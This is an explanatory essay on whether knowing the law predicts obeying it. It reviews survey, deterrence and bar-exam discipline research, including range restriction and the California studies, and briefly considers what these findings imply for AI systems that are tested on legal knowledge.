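# Whether knowing the law predicts obeying it: evidence from people, and what it implies for AI systems

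## What the question means and how it can be tested

Darley, Robinson and Carlsmith note in *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law* that the justice system depends on citizens knowing what conduct the criminal code forbids and acting accordingly. Licensed professions go further and examine candidates before letting them practise. People might infer that someone who scores well on a law exam will obey the law, and they might infer the same about a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that passes one. Having the rules to hand does not guarantee following them, even in clerical work. In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, Dahl and Martínez (2025) gave a leading model the relevant rules for formatting legal citations, and it still got more than a third of the citations wrong.

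The question is whether legal knowledge predicts law-abiding conduct. Legal knowledge is what a person can correctly state or recognise about the rules that apply to them, and researchers usually measure it with a test or survey. Law-abiding conduct is behaviour within the rules, whatever the motive. It depends on what people can recite, but also on their propensity, meaning what they tend to do when free to act. Researchers seldom observe conduct directly, so they use proxies such as sanctions, audits and self-reports.

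### Three claims that people run together

The necessity claim is that people must know a rule to comply with it. C-LAB, a research group at the University of Amsterdam, asks on its project page *Legal knowledge and compliance* how people can obey the law if they do not know its rules. One answer, from the legal scholar Benjamin van Rooij, is that people may comply without sound legal knowledge where social norms match the law (quoted in Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review*, 2021). In his chapter *Do People Know the Law?* (2021), van Rooij accepts that people should know the law if it is to shape their behaviour, but questions the view that compliance runs directly from rule to conduct.

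The claim that people must know a law to obey it is more plausible for some rules than for others. *Ignorance of Law Is an Excuse* (Kahan, 1997) uses the lawyers' distinction between acts that are wrong in themselves and acts that are wrong only because the law forbids them. People can refrain from robbery without reading a penal code, but they can't work out from conscience alone that they must file a tax return or report certain financial transactions. Even for duties like these, knowing the law may be necessary for reliable compliance but far from sufficient.

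The association claim is that people who know more law comply more, on average. A licensing body that only wants to select candidates can use scores on a test of legal knowledge to predict compliance without understanding why the two are related, as long as the association holds for future candidates.

The stronger, causal claim is that teaching people the law makes them more likely to obey it. An employer that pays for compliance training relies on this claim. An association between knowledge and obedience does not establish it, because people who know more may differ in other ways. A weak association among experts does not refute it either, because teaching may make beginners much more likely to obey but have little effect on people who already know the basics.

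### Five explanations for a link

If a study finds a link between legal knowledge and conduct, at least five explanations could account for it, and more than one may apply at once.

*Mistake prevention* is the simplest explanation. People who know a rule do not break it by accident. This explanation applies mainly to technical rules and to people who already want to comply.

*Expected cost* concerns people who weigh the gains from an offence against the perceived sanction, which is the punishment they believe it carries and how likely they think that punishment is. Accurate knowledge can raise or lower the perceived sanction. Someone who thinks that an offence worth $500 carries a one-in-ten chance of a $10,000 fine faces an expected cost of $1,000 and holds back. If that person learns that the chance is really one in fifty, the expected cost drops to $200 and the offence becomes profitable.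 *Does Criminal Law Deter?* (Robinson, 2004) sets out three conditions for deterrence, of which a written test checks only the first: potential offenders must know the rule, be able to use that knowledge when they act, and then judge that offending would leave them worse off.

The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called the person who attends only to such consequences the "bad man". Kahan starts from this figure, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI systems between accepting law as a standard and merely avoiding sanctions.

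*Exploitation* is the use of legal knowledge to find gaps in the rules or to avoid detection. Kahan argues that private knowledge of the law "isn't unambiguously good", because the easier it is to discover what the law says, the easier it is to exploit the gaps between what is immoral and what is illegal. People who successfully use a gap stay within the rules, so they count here as law-abiding even if they defeat the rule's purpose. People who hide a violation do not, although the two groups may look identical in official records.

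Relying on a supposed gap in the law can also go wrong. Kahan describes Julio Marrero, a guard at a federal prison in Connecticut, who concluded from the state's statutes that he could carry a handgun in New York without a licence. His criminal justice instructor and local gun dealers read New York's statutes the same way, as did three of the six judges who considered the question. The state's highest court still refused to let him plead the mistake. Marrero's fairly careful study of the law had led him to break it. Kahan's essay is an argument about legal doctrine, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

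In the *stand-in* case, the score matters only as a sign of something else, such as diligence, self-control or a comfortable upbringing. These may separately raise exam scores and improve conduct. The score can still predict conduct, but it becomes a less reliable predictor if coaching raises scores without changing these underlying factors.

*Reverse causation* occurs when people learn the law through their own conduct. A person arrested for an offence learns what it is called and what sentence it carries. Offenders may then know more law than other people, even though that knowledge played no part in the offence. People can also learn the law by complying with it, as when someone picks up the tax rules by completing a return every year.

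The explanations lead to different expectations about what a study would find:

| Explanation | Expected link between knowledge and compliance | Expected effect of teaching the law |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake prevention | Positive, mostly for technical rules | More compliance |
| Expected cost | Positive if people had underestimated the sanction, negative if they had overestimated it | The same, in either direction |
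| Exploitation | None or negative in real conduct, but possibly positive in official records | Cleaner records, without better conduct |
| Stand-in | Usually positive | None |
| Reverse causation | Negative if offending teaches, positive if complying teaches | None |

### Measurement problems

The most basic difficulty is that many violations leave no trace. Van Rooij and Sokol point out in *Compliance as the Interaction between Rules and Behavior*, their introduction to a handbook on compliance, that most people who break the law do not want to tell researchers about it. When violations rise in enforcement data, researchers can't tell from the data alone whether people are offending more or the authorities are catching more offenders. A disciplinary record, the list of sanctions that a professional regulator has imposed, has the same limitation because it omits misconduct that clients never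 reported or investigators never proved.

A reader who sees only one measure of the link between scores and discipline may get the wrong impression, as an invented example shows. Suppose that over ten years a regulator sanctions 2 in every 100 low-scoring professionals and 1 in every 100 high-scoring ones. The relative risk is two, meaning that low scorers are twice as likely to be sanctioned, but the absolute difference is one percentage point. A licensing body that replaced 100 low scorers with high scorers would expect one sanction instead of two, and would turn away 98 people who would not have been sanctioned. If the two groups are the same size, the correlation between score group and discipline is only about 0.04.

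The same records could also occur if both groups broke the rules equally often. Perhaps 10 in every 100 people in each group did so, and the regulator caught two of the ten low scorers but only one of the ten high scorers, because the high scorers knew better how to hide their violations. Exploitation would then have produced the whole gap.

Rare outcomes also produce little data. A study needs roughly 2,300 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between a 1 per cent risk and a 2 per cent risk at the usual threshold of statistical significance. A smaller study may well miss a real doubling of the risk.

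Confounders are third factors that affect both the exam score and the conduct. Diligence may be one. Type of practice may be another, since a lawyer who handles clients' money every day has more reason to know the rules about it and more chances to break them. Researchers can adjust statistically only for the confounders they have measured. They can also adjust for too much. If a poor score pushes people into riskier work, that work is part of how the score affects conduct, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect under study.

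### Range restriction

People who never pass a professional exam do not go on to practise, so researchers have no professional conduct to observe for them. This leaves only comparisons between people who barely passed and people who passed easily. Observing only people within a narrow band of scores weakens the correlation between scores and conduct, an effect called range restriction.

Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, illustrate it with an employer that promotes staff purely on a test of job knowledge. The employer wants to know how well the test predicts performance among all applicants, but has performance data only for those it promoted. Let *r* be the correlation among all candidates, and let *u* be the standard deviation of scores among those selected, divided by the standard deviation among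 all candidates. The formula that Hunter and colleagues give for the correlation a researcher will observe can be written as:

observed correlation = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If *r* = 0.30 and *u* = 0.5, meaning that scores in the selected group have half the spread of those in the full group, the numerator is 0.15. The denominator is the square root of 1 − 0.09 + 0.0225, or about 0.966. The observed correlation is therefore about 0.16, roughly half the original. A study needs about 85 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, but around 300 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.16.

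The severity of the restriction depends on the cut score, the lowest score that passes. If scores follow a bell curve, *u* is 0.5 when an exam passes only about the top 27 per cent of candidates. When an exam passes about 70 per cent, *u* is roughly 0.7, and the correlation of 0.30 falls only to about 0.21.

Real test data show a similar pattern. *Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics text, uses the scores of people who took both main US college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. The two scores correlate at 0.66 across the whole sample and at 0.43 among people with SAT scores above 1200. In that higher-scoring group *u* is 0.51, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.41.

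Researchers can reverse the calculation to estimate the correlation among all candidates, but they should treat the estimate with caution. The formula assumes a straight-line relation and an equal spread of outcomes at every score. Discipline is a rare yes-or-no event, so it fits these assumptions poorly. If the risk is concentrated among people far below the cut score, a study of those who passed can't measure it, even with the formula.

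The correction also assumes that people were selected on the test score itself. Hunter and colleagues argue that in most data sets they were selected on something related to the score, in which case the standard correction is too small. They estimate that earlier reviews therefore understated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance by about 25 per cent. Legal exams probably involve both forms of selection, since students must first be admitted to law school and then pass the exam.

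A weak finding is not evidence of a strong link, even if range restriction may have affected it. If the correlation among all candidates is zero, it is also zero among those who passed. Anyone who argues that range restriction has hidden a link needs to show how much the spread of scores shrank.

### Ranking the designs

The cases below use four kinds of study, listed here from weakest to strongest as evidence on the causal claim: surveys, linked records, natural experiments and randomised trials.

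A survey typically asks people about their knowledge and their conduct at the same time. It can cover people who never passed an exam and offences that nobody detected. But respondents may lie, and their answers do not establish whether the knowledge or the conduct came first. A survey may still be enough to test the claim that people must know a law to obey it, because people who comply with a rule they cannot state are evidence against that claim.

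Researchers can link exam scores to records of later sanctions or complaints. Because the exam comes first, candidates cannot have learned the answers from later misconduct. The results can still be distorted by confounders, undetected violations and range restriction.

A natural experiment is a rule change or accident that exposes similar people to different conditions. For example, a state might drop an exam requirement while its neighbour keeps one. If conduct in the two states had been moving in parallel, and nothing else changed at the same time, a later divergence is reasonable evidence that the requirement made a difference. Researchers need to check both conditions. Even then, it may be unclear whether the exam worked by teaching people law or by keeping some of them out.

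A randomised trial assigns the teaching by chance. With enough participants, diligence, upbringing and past offending will be about equal in both groups, whether or not anyone measured them, which largely rules out stand-in and reverse causation as explanations. But Van Rooij and Sokol caution that laboratory experiments may not reflect real life, and that field experiments are possible only for some kinds of conduct. They favour no single method, and note that the designs best suited to showing cause may miss much of what shapes compliance in practice.

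The ranking also assumes that the outcome measure is good. A trial that ends with a quiz, or with a question about what participants intend to do, measures knowledge or intention rather than conduct. Good audit records may be better evidence of how people behave.

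## The public: knowledge of criminal penalties and offending

Most people know that burglary is illegal, but many could not state the maximum prison term for it. Knowing what the law forbids should help people avoid breaking it by mistake, while knowing the penalty should change how much punishment they expect for an offence. Surveys have found widespread public ignorance of both what the law forbids and what the penalties are.

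### What people know about the rules

Van Rooij's 2021 review, *Do People Know the Law?*, covers studies of employment, family affairs, criminal justice, education and health care. Ignorance and misunderstanding of the law were common in all five areas, among professionals as well as laypeople, although some groups knew some laws better than others. People also tended to assume that the law matched their own norms.

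Many people get even simple questions about the law wrong. In a 2017 survey that Brian Tamanaha reviews in the online law journal Jotwell, Arden Rowell asked 869 people in six US states about ten legal topics, including whether their state had an income tax and whether it had the death penalty. Respondents answered incorrectly about a third of the time. The share of correct answers ranged from 47 per cent, on whether people must report a felony to the police, to 83 per cent, on state taxes. Respondents did no better on the topics they considered important.

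People can get about half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so a score of two-thirds reflects less knowledge than it appears to. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, that score would mean they knew only a third of the answers.

Some mistakes about the law probably make people more cautious. Almost two-thirds of the Texans and Montanans in Rowell's survey wrongly believed that their state banned texting while driving. A driver who doesn't text because of that belief gets the survey question wrong but drives more safely than the law requires.

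Darley and colleagues tested whether people know the law of their own state. They chose four rules on which one or two states depart from the rest, and gave the same four stories to 203 state university employees in Wisconsin, Texas, North Dakota and South Dakota. In one story, a man hurrying to the cinema passes several public telephones without calling for help for a woman with a serious head injury. Respondents first said what punishment they thought was right, then what they thought their state would impose. If they knew the law, their answers to the second question should have differed sharply between states.

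| Conduct in the story | State with the unusual rule | Does that state punish it? | Residents there who expected punishment | Residents of the other states who expected punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to call for help for an injured stranger | Wisconsin | Yes | 36% | 39% |
| Killing an attacker instead of retreating safely | North Dakota and Wisconsin | Yes | 79% | 71% |
| Failing to report a friend's felony | South Dakota | Yes | 80% | 76% |
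| Shooting a fleeing burglar to recover property | Texas | No | 49% | 77% |

Only the Texans' answers clearly differed from everyone else's. On the other three rules, the differences between states were small enough to be due to chance.

The South Dakota result shows why a correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge. Eighty per cent of respondents there correctly thought their state punished people for failing to report a felony, but 76 per cent of respondents in the other three states wrongly thought the same of theirs. Researchers who had surveyed only South Dakota might have concluded that the public knew this law well.

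Respondents seem to have inferred the law from their own opinions. In all four stories, the punishment a person favoured predicted the punishment they expected from the state. The state's actual law predicted expectations only in the Texas case. Respondents had lived in their states for 28 years on average, and those who had lived there longest did no better than newer residents.

Darley and colleagues suspect that even the Texans were reporting their own attitudes. They think Texans were already lenient towards people who defend property with force, and that the legislature wrote that leniency into law. The difference between Texas and the other states disappeared once the researchers adjusted for these attitudes, although they could not rule out that the law had shaped the attitudes.

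The study was small, and only 29 per cent of the people the researchers approached took part. It had an 85 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between states, so it could have missed a small one. The researchers also deliberately chose rules that people cannot derive from shared moral beliefs. The results are therefore good evidence of ignorance where the law departs from what people expect, but not of ignorance about murder or robbery.

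### What people know about penalties

In 1966 the California Assembly Committee on Criminal Procedure began to examine whether criminal penalties worked, and in 1968 it published a progress report, *Deterrent effects of criminal sanctions*. The committee found that the general population knew least about criminal penalties and that people who had engaged in crime knew most. It also found no evidence that severe penalties deter crime more effectively than milder ones, according to Crowther's *Crimes, Penalties, and Legislatures* (1969), a summary from the Assembly's research office.

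Offenders in the survey knew more about penalties than everyone else, the opposite of what we would expect if this knowledge kept people out of trouble. Reverse causation is a likely explanation, since people may learn the penalties because they offend. The survey therefore does not show that learning about penalties leads people to offend. But selecting the people who knew the penalties best would still have selected many offenders.

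A later study, *Public Knowledge of Statutory Penalties* (Williams, Gibbs and Erickson, 1980), used interviews with 2,400 adults in Tucson, Arizona, about nineteen types of crime. The maximum sentences respondents believed applied were at least moderately correlated with the real maximums in the state's code.

A correlation of this kind does not require accurate knowledge. Someone who guesses double the true maximum for every crime gets every answer wrong and still produces a perfect correlation. People can also put crimes in roughly the right order by judging how serious they are. Further analysis by Williams and colleagues suggested that respondents' answers reflected the penalties they thought appropriate and not necessarily any knowledge of the code.

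In *Potential for Crime and Knowledge of Legal Sanctions*, Williams and Erickson (1981) used the same interviews to compare how accurately respondents perceived maximum prison sentences by sex, age, ethnicity and education. They found that the groups were far more similar than different, and concluded that all of them lacked knowledge.

### From penalty to decision

Deterrence theory predicts that changing a penalty will change behaviour, which requires people to know more than which crimes are worse than others. The prediction depends on several steps. A legislature sets a penalty, and police, prosecutors and courts turn it into actual punishment, with a certain likelihood, severity and speed. That punishment must then shape the perceived sanction, which is the punishment people expect. When an opportunity arises, a potential offender weighs the perceived sanction against the gain and decides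 whether to offend.

In *Do Citizens Accurately Perceive Marijuana Sanction Risks?*, MacCoun, Pacula and colleagues (2008) list three assumptions behind the claim that lighter penalties for marijuana will increase its use, and each can fail: the change in the statute must change what officials do, other changes in enforcement must not offset this, and the public must know about the new penalty and take it into account.

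The deterrent effect of harsher punishment depends on how much the public notices it. Suppose, for illustration, that a 10 per cent rise in the perceived sanction would reduce an offence by 5 per cent. If a 10 per cent rise in actual punishment raises the perceived sanction by only 1 per cent, it will reduce the offence by only about 0.5 per cent. If perceptions do not change, the harsher punishment deters nobody new, however much people fear punishment. It could still reduce crime by keeping offenders in prison, but that effect does not depend on anyone's knowledge.

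Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005), in *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, tested whether people's perceptions of punishment follow actual punishment. They telephoned 1,500 residents of 54 large urban US counties and asked how likely, severe or swift punishment was in their own county for homicide, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary. They then compared these estimates with punishment records from the same period.

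The study estimated the link between actual and perceived punishment 20 times, using five measures of punishment for each of four crimes. Three estimates were statistically significant, two positive and one negative, and 17 were not distinguishable from zero. At the usual threshold of significance, 20 tests would produce about one significant result by chance if there were no link. People in counties that punished more heavily did not consistently believe that punishment there was heavier.

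In a related study, Kleck and a co-author also found that residents of counties with a high police presence perceived a slightly lower risk of arrest, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary of the work, *Gary Kleck*.

These findings matter for deterrence research as a whole because many studies compare crime rates with actual punishment levels across places or years, without asking people what they believed those levels were. Kleck (2016) argues in *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks* that all such studies use actual punishment as a proxy for perceived punishment, often without saying so.

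*Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) compared rank orders instead of raw numbers, using data from 1,500 respondents in 54 urban counties, and still found significant differences between the perceived and actual rankings for the certainty, severity and speed of punishment. Rankings may be a fairer test of knowledge because work in behavioural economics suggests that people may choose an arbitrary number for an unfamiliar quantity but still put several such quantities in a sensible order. For example, a respondent might badly overestimate the chance of arrest for both burglary and robbery but know which is higher.

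The marijuana study is a more direct test of whether people notice a change in the law. About a dozen US states "decriminalised" possession of small amounts in the 1970s, which usually meant replacing a possible jail term with a civil penalty. Using a national survey of adults, MacCoun and colleagues found that the share of people who believed they could go to jail for possession was similar in states that had removed jail terms and states that had not.

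People had once been more aware of the difference. MacCoun and colleagues describe surveys of high-school seniors from the late 1970s, in which students in the states that changed their laws came to expect lower penalties, while students elsewhere did not. Young people, at least, can therefore learn of a recent legal change. The later survey covered all adults, so its different result may reflect age as well as fading memory.

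The survey answers may also be less mistaken than they look. MacCoun and colleagues cite research in three Maryland counties where a third of people arrested for marijuana possession spent time in jail before trial, although almost none were sentenced to incarceration. They also report that by 2000 the states that had removed criminal status from minor possession did not have systematically lower arrest rates. Someone who expects possession to lead to jail may be wrong about the statute and still have a reasonable idea of what could happen. Researchers usually score answers about legal knowledge against the statute, but deterrence depends on what people expect officials to do.

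None of these studies shows that punishment has no deterrent effect. They compare places that all punish the crimes, or at least still prohibit the drug. People in every county may fear punishment to a similar degree and offend less because of it. Early surveys that MacCoun and colleagues review found that the public exaggerates the risk of arrest and punishment for many crimes. Where people overestimate the risk, telling them the actual risk could weaken deterrence.

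### Learning from arrest and trial

Surveys of the general public miss what people learn from breaking the law, and that depends on whether they are caught. In the research that MacCoun and colleagues summarise, people with experience of arrest, as offenders, victims or acquaintances, expected a higher risk of arrest than other people did. People who had offended without being punished expected a lower risk than the non-offending public did, and their estimates were more accurate.

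For many offences, escaping arrest will be much more common than being arrested. MacCoun and a colleague have estimated that a marijuana user faces a 3 per cent risk of arrest in a year of use. If the risk stayed constant and each year were independent of the last, about 74 per cent of people who used the drug for ten years would never be arrested, so most users would learn from experience that arrest is rare.

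Much less research covers how people learn about sentences. The criminologist Robert Apel noted in a 2013 review that existing studies dealt only with the experience of arrest, so they could not show how conviction, imprisonment or sentence length affects perceptions.

At the age of criminal majority, the adult courts take over from the juvenile courts. *Learning by doing*, Philippe's working paper on how offenders learn the law, summarises a 2009 study by Randi Hjalmarsson of young Americans who reached that age. They correctly came to expect more severe punishment, but their expectations changed much less than actual punishment did. This change in expectations had no effect on the crime they reported committing. They seem to have learned something true about the law without changing their conduct, but the outcome is self-reported, and a small change in expectations may have had an effect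 too small to detect.

The strongest evidence that learning a penalty can change conduct comes from France. *Learning by Offending* (Philippe, 2024) studied a reform that imposed minimum sentences on recidivists from August 2007. French law treats someone as a recidivist only if they commit the same or a related type of offence within five years. The minimum sentences therefore apply to a burglary after a shoplifting conviction, but not to drug use after a burglary conviction.

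Researchers could use this distinction to tell whether offenders understood the reform or had only heard that the courts were getting tougher. According to the working paper, recidivists received on average 3.5 more months in prison after the reform, an increase of 67 per cent, and four more months of probation. Sentences for people who had committed unrelated offences did not change. The press covered the reform widely but seldom explained whom it affected. Only two of 37 articles in *Le Monde* clearly set out the legal definition.

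Philippe first looked at the months around the reform. Recidivists' offences did not fall compared with those of first-time offenders and of repeat offenders outside the legal definition. A fall would have been expected if recidivists had learned about the reform from the news.

He then followed people for four years after their trial or release from prison. He compared recidivists who had offended just before the reform with those who had offended just after it, and used other repeat offenders to account for general trends. People who had faced the new law later committed fewer offences of the kinds it would punish more heavily, a fall of about 8 per cent of the average number. Their other offences hardly changed, so the fall is unlikely to be due simply to longer prison stays or ageing.

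Attending the trial seems to have mattered. Judges had to refer to the new law when they explained their decisions, and offenders who were present later avoided the targeted offences. Those who missed their trial but still received the harsher sentence did not. Co-defendants of recidivists also committed fewer targeted offences, even though the court had not sentenced them under the new rule. Former accomplices who were not at the trial did not change their behaviour, and neither did defendants who were in court that day for a different case.

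The co-defendants' response suggests that people can learn from hearing a rule explained, without suffering the penalty themselves. But the co-defendants also watched an associate receive a long sentence, which is more vivid than reading about the penalty in a leaflet. People who attend their trials may also differ from those who stay away. Philippe never tested what anyone knew about the law, so the learning is inferred from later convictions. If some offenders responded by hiding targeted offences better, convictions would fall in the same way.

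The finding that publicity had no effect is less certain. *How far do criminal understand the criminal law?*, Philippe's earlier analysis of the reform using a different statistical method, found that the law at first deterred targeted and untargeted offences equally, but only the effect on targeted offences lasted. On that account, offenders initially believed the misleading publicity and later worked out the real rule. In both analyses, offenders eventually distinguished the offences the reform covered from those it did not.

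A cleaner test would be to tell a random half of a group what penalty they face and then compare how often each half offends. Tax authorities have run trials like this using letters, and some law courses for adolescents also allow comparisons. Programmes against ordinary crime tend to combine information with other measures, which makes the effect of the information hard to isolate. Philippe gives the example of Project Safe Neighborhoods in the United States, which combined longer sentences with workshops and a publicity campaign.

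### Whether likely offenders know more

A defender of deterrence might say that surveys of the general public ask the wrong people. Most residents of Tucson were never going to commit a robbery, so they had no reason to learn the sentence for it. Deterrence would still work if the few people who seriously consider robbery knew the penalty.

The California survey supports this reply, as does the finding that people who offend without punishment have more accurate perceptions. But Kleck's 2005 study counts against it, having found no significant difference between the risk perceptions of criminals and non-criminals, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. The French evidence also counts against it, and is a better test because the reform applied to people already convicted of a similar offence, who had good reason to find out about it. In the 2024 analysis, they responded to the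 reform only after they or a co-defendant had been through a trial.

These findings may not conflict as much as they appear to. Frequent offenders may have a good idea of the chance of arrest but a poor idea of the sentence, because they can learn from experience how often the police catch them but not what a new sentencing rule says. MacCoun and colleagues mention a survey of prison and jail inmates in which a majority said that, when they offended, they had thought they were unlikely to be caught. That may well have been an accurate estimate for a single offence, even though everyone surveyed was in custody.

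The reply may defend deterrence theory, but it does not justify inferring lawful conduct from legal knowledge. If likely offenders know the penalties best, then knowledge of penalties is associated with more offending across the population, even if that knowledge reduces how much each offender offends.

### Moral intuition in place of legal knowledge

People may not need to know the law if it matches what they already think is right. *Quotation of the Day 2642* (DBx, 2018) quotes a legal scholar who takes this view, arguing that ordinary people have neither the time nor the training to learn criminal codes, and that even professors of criminal law rarely know much about what is criminal where they live. In the scholar's view, most people avoid serious wrongdoing because they know that others consider it seriously bad, and only secondarily because it could send them to prison. Tamanaha similarly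 suggests in Jotwell that the match between the law and people's intuitions about it may be what matters. If the two match, people's knowledge of the law would be correct in practice, if not literally.

This argument is strong for the most serious crimes, and crime rates in Arizona give it some support. Williams and Gibbs (1981), in *Deterrence and Knowledge of Statutory Penalties*, found that some types of crime with higher maximum penalties had lower rates, as deterrence theory predicts. But the public also condemns these crimes more strongly, and the link with penalties became doubtful once the researchers accounted for this disapproval. They suggest that rates for some crimes depend less on legal punishment than on social condemnation, although their data could not fully separate the two.

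The argument is weaker where the law requires something people do not expect. In the study by Darley and colleagues, 64 per cent of Wisconsin respondents did not expect their state to punish someone who leaves an injured stranger without help. Wisconsin does punish this, so moral intuition had not led them to the right answer about the law. It might still lead many of them to call an ambulance. The study did not measure behaviour, so it cannot show how often intuition fails to lead people to obey the law.

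The unusual laws also did not seem to have changed people's moral views. Wisconsin respondents were no more inclined than others to punish the man who left the injured woman, and South Dakotans were no more inclined to punish someone who fails to report a felony. Darley and colleagues searched newspapers in the state capitals for coverage of the new duties from when the laws passed and found none. They also found no reports of prosecutions under these laws. They remark that people who get the written code wrong may, in a sense, be right about how officials apply it.

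The gap between law and intuition is likely to be widest for regulatory offences, which Darley and colleagues left out because they thought people were unlikely to know about them. The case that people must know a law to obey it is strongest for rules of this kind, such as the duty to file a tax return.

The overlap between law and morality also affects what a test of legal knowledge measures. If people answer questions about criminal law by consulting their own moral views, those with conventional views will tend to score well where the law matches those views. They may also be less likely to commit crimes, because they think crime is wrong. Their scores would then indicate their moral views, which teaching them the correct answers would not change.

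Knowing the penalty can affect even people who do not care whether an act is wrong. The French offenders already had convictions for similar offences, so they probably did not learn from the trial that theft or violence was illegal. They learned the penalty for reoffending, and some of them responded to it. But MacCoun and colleagues' summary of research on marijuana use suggests that the perceived chance of punishment has a modest deterrent effect, while the effect of perceived severity is weak and unreliable. A test that asks people to state maximum sentences therefore measures perceived severity, the less useful of the two.

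## Lawyers: bar exam scores and later discipline

Lawyers are easier to study than the general public because almost all of them have taken a test of legal knowledge and their regulators keep records of misconduct. In the United States, nearly every state requires law graduates to pass a bar exam before they can practise. Researchers have compared the exam results of lawyers in California, Tennessee and Connecticut with their later disciplinary records. In all three states, lawyers who did worse on the exam were more likely to face discipline. But most lawyers with poor results never face public discipline, and it is unclear how much of the difference in discipline rates is due to legal knowledge.

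### What the exam tests and what regulators punish

Most states use a bar exam with three parts: 200 multiple-choice questions, half-hour essays, and two 90-minute tasks that test practical skills. In the version that most states share, these count for 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the score. Markovic (2022), in *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?*, says the exam measures substantive legal knowledge and the ability to spot legal issues quickly without books. Candidates do not have to advise a client or negotiate. States generally test lawyers' conduct rules on a separate exam, the MPRE.

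Regulators mostly discipline lawyers for failings other than incompetence. Markovic reports that only about 4 per cent of disciplinary cases in Connecticut concerned competence. The most common violations involved poor communication, lack of diligence, mishandling of clients' property, fees and conflicts of interest. JURIST (2020), a legal news site, similarly reported that incompetent representation was not a major source of complaints or discipline in Illinois, based on the regulator's annual reports.

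These figures limit how much mistake prevention can explain. Ignoring a client's calls for three months, for example, is not a mistake about the law. A lawyer could break some of the more technical rules on client money by accident, but those are conduct rules, which the bar exam is not mainly designed to test. The 4 per cent figure may still understate the role of legal knowledge, because a lawyer who does not know how to handle a case may keep putting it off, and the regulator would probably record the delay as neglect.

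### Estimating scores in California

*The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* (Anderson and Muller, 2019) is the largest of the three studies. California was under pressure to lower its passing score of 1440 out of 2,000, the second highest in the country, and Anderson and Muller wanted to estimate how much more discipline would follow. They used a script to collect the public records of 240,707 lawyers who joined the California bar between 1975 and 2016. Of these, 6,453 (2.7 per cent) had a record of discipline, including 1,877 who had lost their licences and 1,150 who had resigned with charges pending.

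The 2.7 per cent figure understates the risk over a whole career, because many of these lawyers had joined the bar recently. Public discipline was very rare in the first ten years of practice. By year 35 about 5 per cent of lawyers had a disciplinary record, and by year 40 about 7 per cent.

Anderson and Muller did not have individual lawyers' bar exam scores, so they estimated them from the law schools that the lawyers attended. They worked out a typical score on the LSAT, the law school admission test, for each school's entering classes of 1996 to 2006. They then converted this into an average bar exam score for the school, using figures from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the national parts of the bar exam. Every graduate of a school received the same estimate.

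This method has some weaknesses. An individual's LSAT score correlates at only 0.57 with their score on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, although averages for whole schools are much easier to predict. The LSAT data also date from long after many of these lawyers graduated. Anderson and Muller argue that this matters little because the ranking of law schools has been fairly stable since the 1920s.

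They checked the estimates against the actual averages that California released for the July 2016 exam. They had predicted 1605 for Stanford, where the true average was 1620, and 1570 for the University of Southern California, where it was 1562. The method therefore seems to estimate a school's average well, but it cannot distinguish a school's best graduate from its worst.

Anderson and Muller then used a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to relate discipline to estimated scores and years in practice among 104,992 lawyers. For a lawyer with 35 years in practice, their equation simplifies to:

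log-odds of discipline = 9.47 − 0.082*s*

Here *s* is the estimated score divided by ten, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of discipline divided by the chance of no discipline. At the cut score of 1440, *s* is 144 and the log-odds are about −2.34, which corresponds to a probability of 8.8 per cent. The model gives these results for other scores:

| Estimated bar exam score | Predicted chance of discipline within 35 years |
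|---|---|
| 1330 (lowest cut score proposed for California) | 19% |
| 1350 | 16.8% |
| 1440 (California's cut score at the time) | 8.8% |
| 1552.5 (average for people who passed first time) | 3.7% |

The predictions for 1330 and 1350 are the least certain. Almost all nationally accredited law schools had predicted averages above 1440, so few schools provide evidence about lower scores. The graduates of those few schools who became California lawyers had met the state's pass mark, so they must have scored higher than their school's average suggests. Anderson and Muller acknowledge this and think the true risk at very low scores is probably even higher than they predict. They also note that a straight-line relationship would put the highest figure closer to 15 per cent than 19.

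### First-time passers and repeat takers

Each lawyer's estimated score depends only on their law school, so the regression compares schools. Lawyers from different schools differ in much more than their knowledge of law. Anderson and Muller therefore ran a second test using a fact about each individual lawyer, the month they joined the bar.

Candidates who pass the July exam usually join the bar in December, and nearly all passed on their first attempt. Those who pass in February usually join in June, and more than half have failed before. After 35 years, 4.7 per cent of the December group had been publicly disciplined, compared with 9.1 per cent of the June group.

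These figures understate the gap between first-time passers and repeat takers, because each group contains some of both. Anderson and Muller adjusted for this with a pair of equations. Their answers imply that about 90 per cent of the December group and 40 per cent of the June group passed first time. If *f* is the discipline rate for first-time passers and *r* the rate for repeat takers, then:

0.9*f* + 0.1*r* = 4.7

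0.4*f* + 0.6*r* = 9.1

Solving the equations gives roughly 3.8 per cent for first-time passers and 12.6 per cent for repeat takers. These estimates are less reliable than the raw figures because Anderson and Muller cite 2018 exam statistics for the mix of candidates, although lawyers with 35 years in practice joined the bar around 1980. The equations also depend on the assumption that first-time passers in February and July carry the same risk.

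The rate for first-time passers is almost identical to the 3.7 per cent that the regression predicts. The prediction fits repeat takers less closely. They averaged 1367.5 on their first attempt, which would give a predicted rate of about 15 per cent. Anderson and Muller argue that people who later reached 1440 probably have a true ability slightly above 1400, which lowers the prediction to 12 per cent. This adjustment is reasonable, but it relies on their judgement.

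Repeat takers also reduce the problem of range restriction, because researchers can observe the conduct of lawyers who first scored below the cut score and later passed. But people who never pass might have had different disciplinary records if they had been admitted. Markovic points out that they are more likely to come from racial minorities and poorer backgrounds, and that some may give up because they can't afford another attempt.

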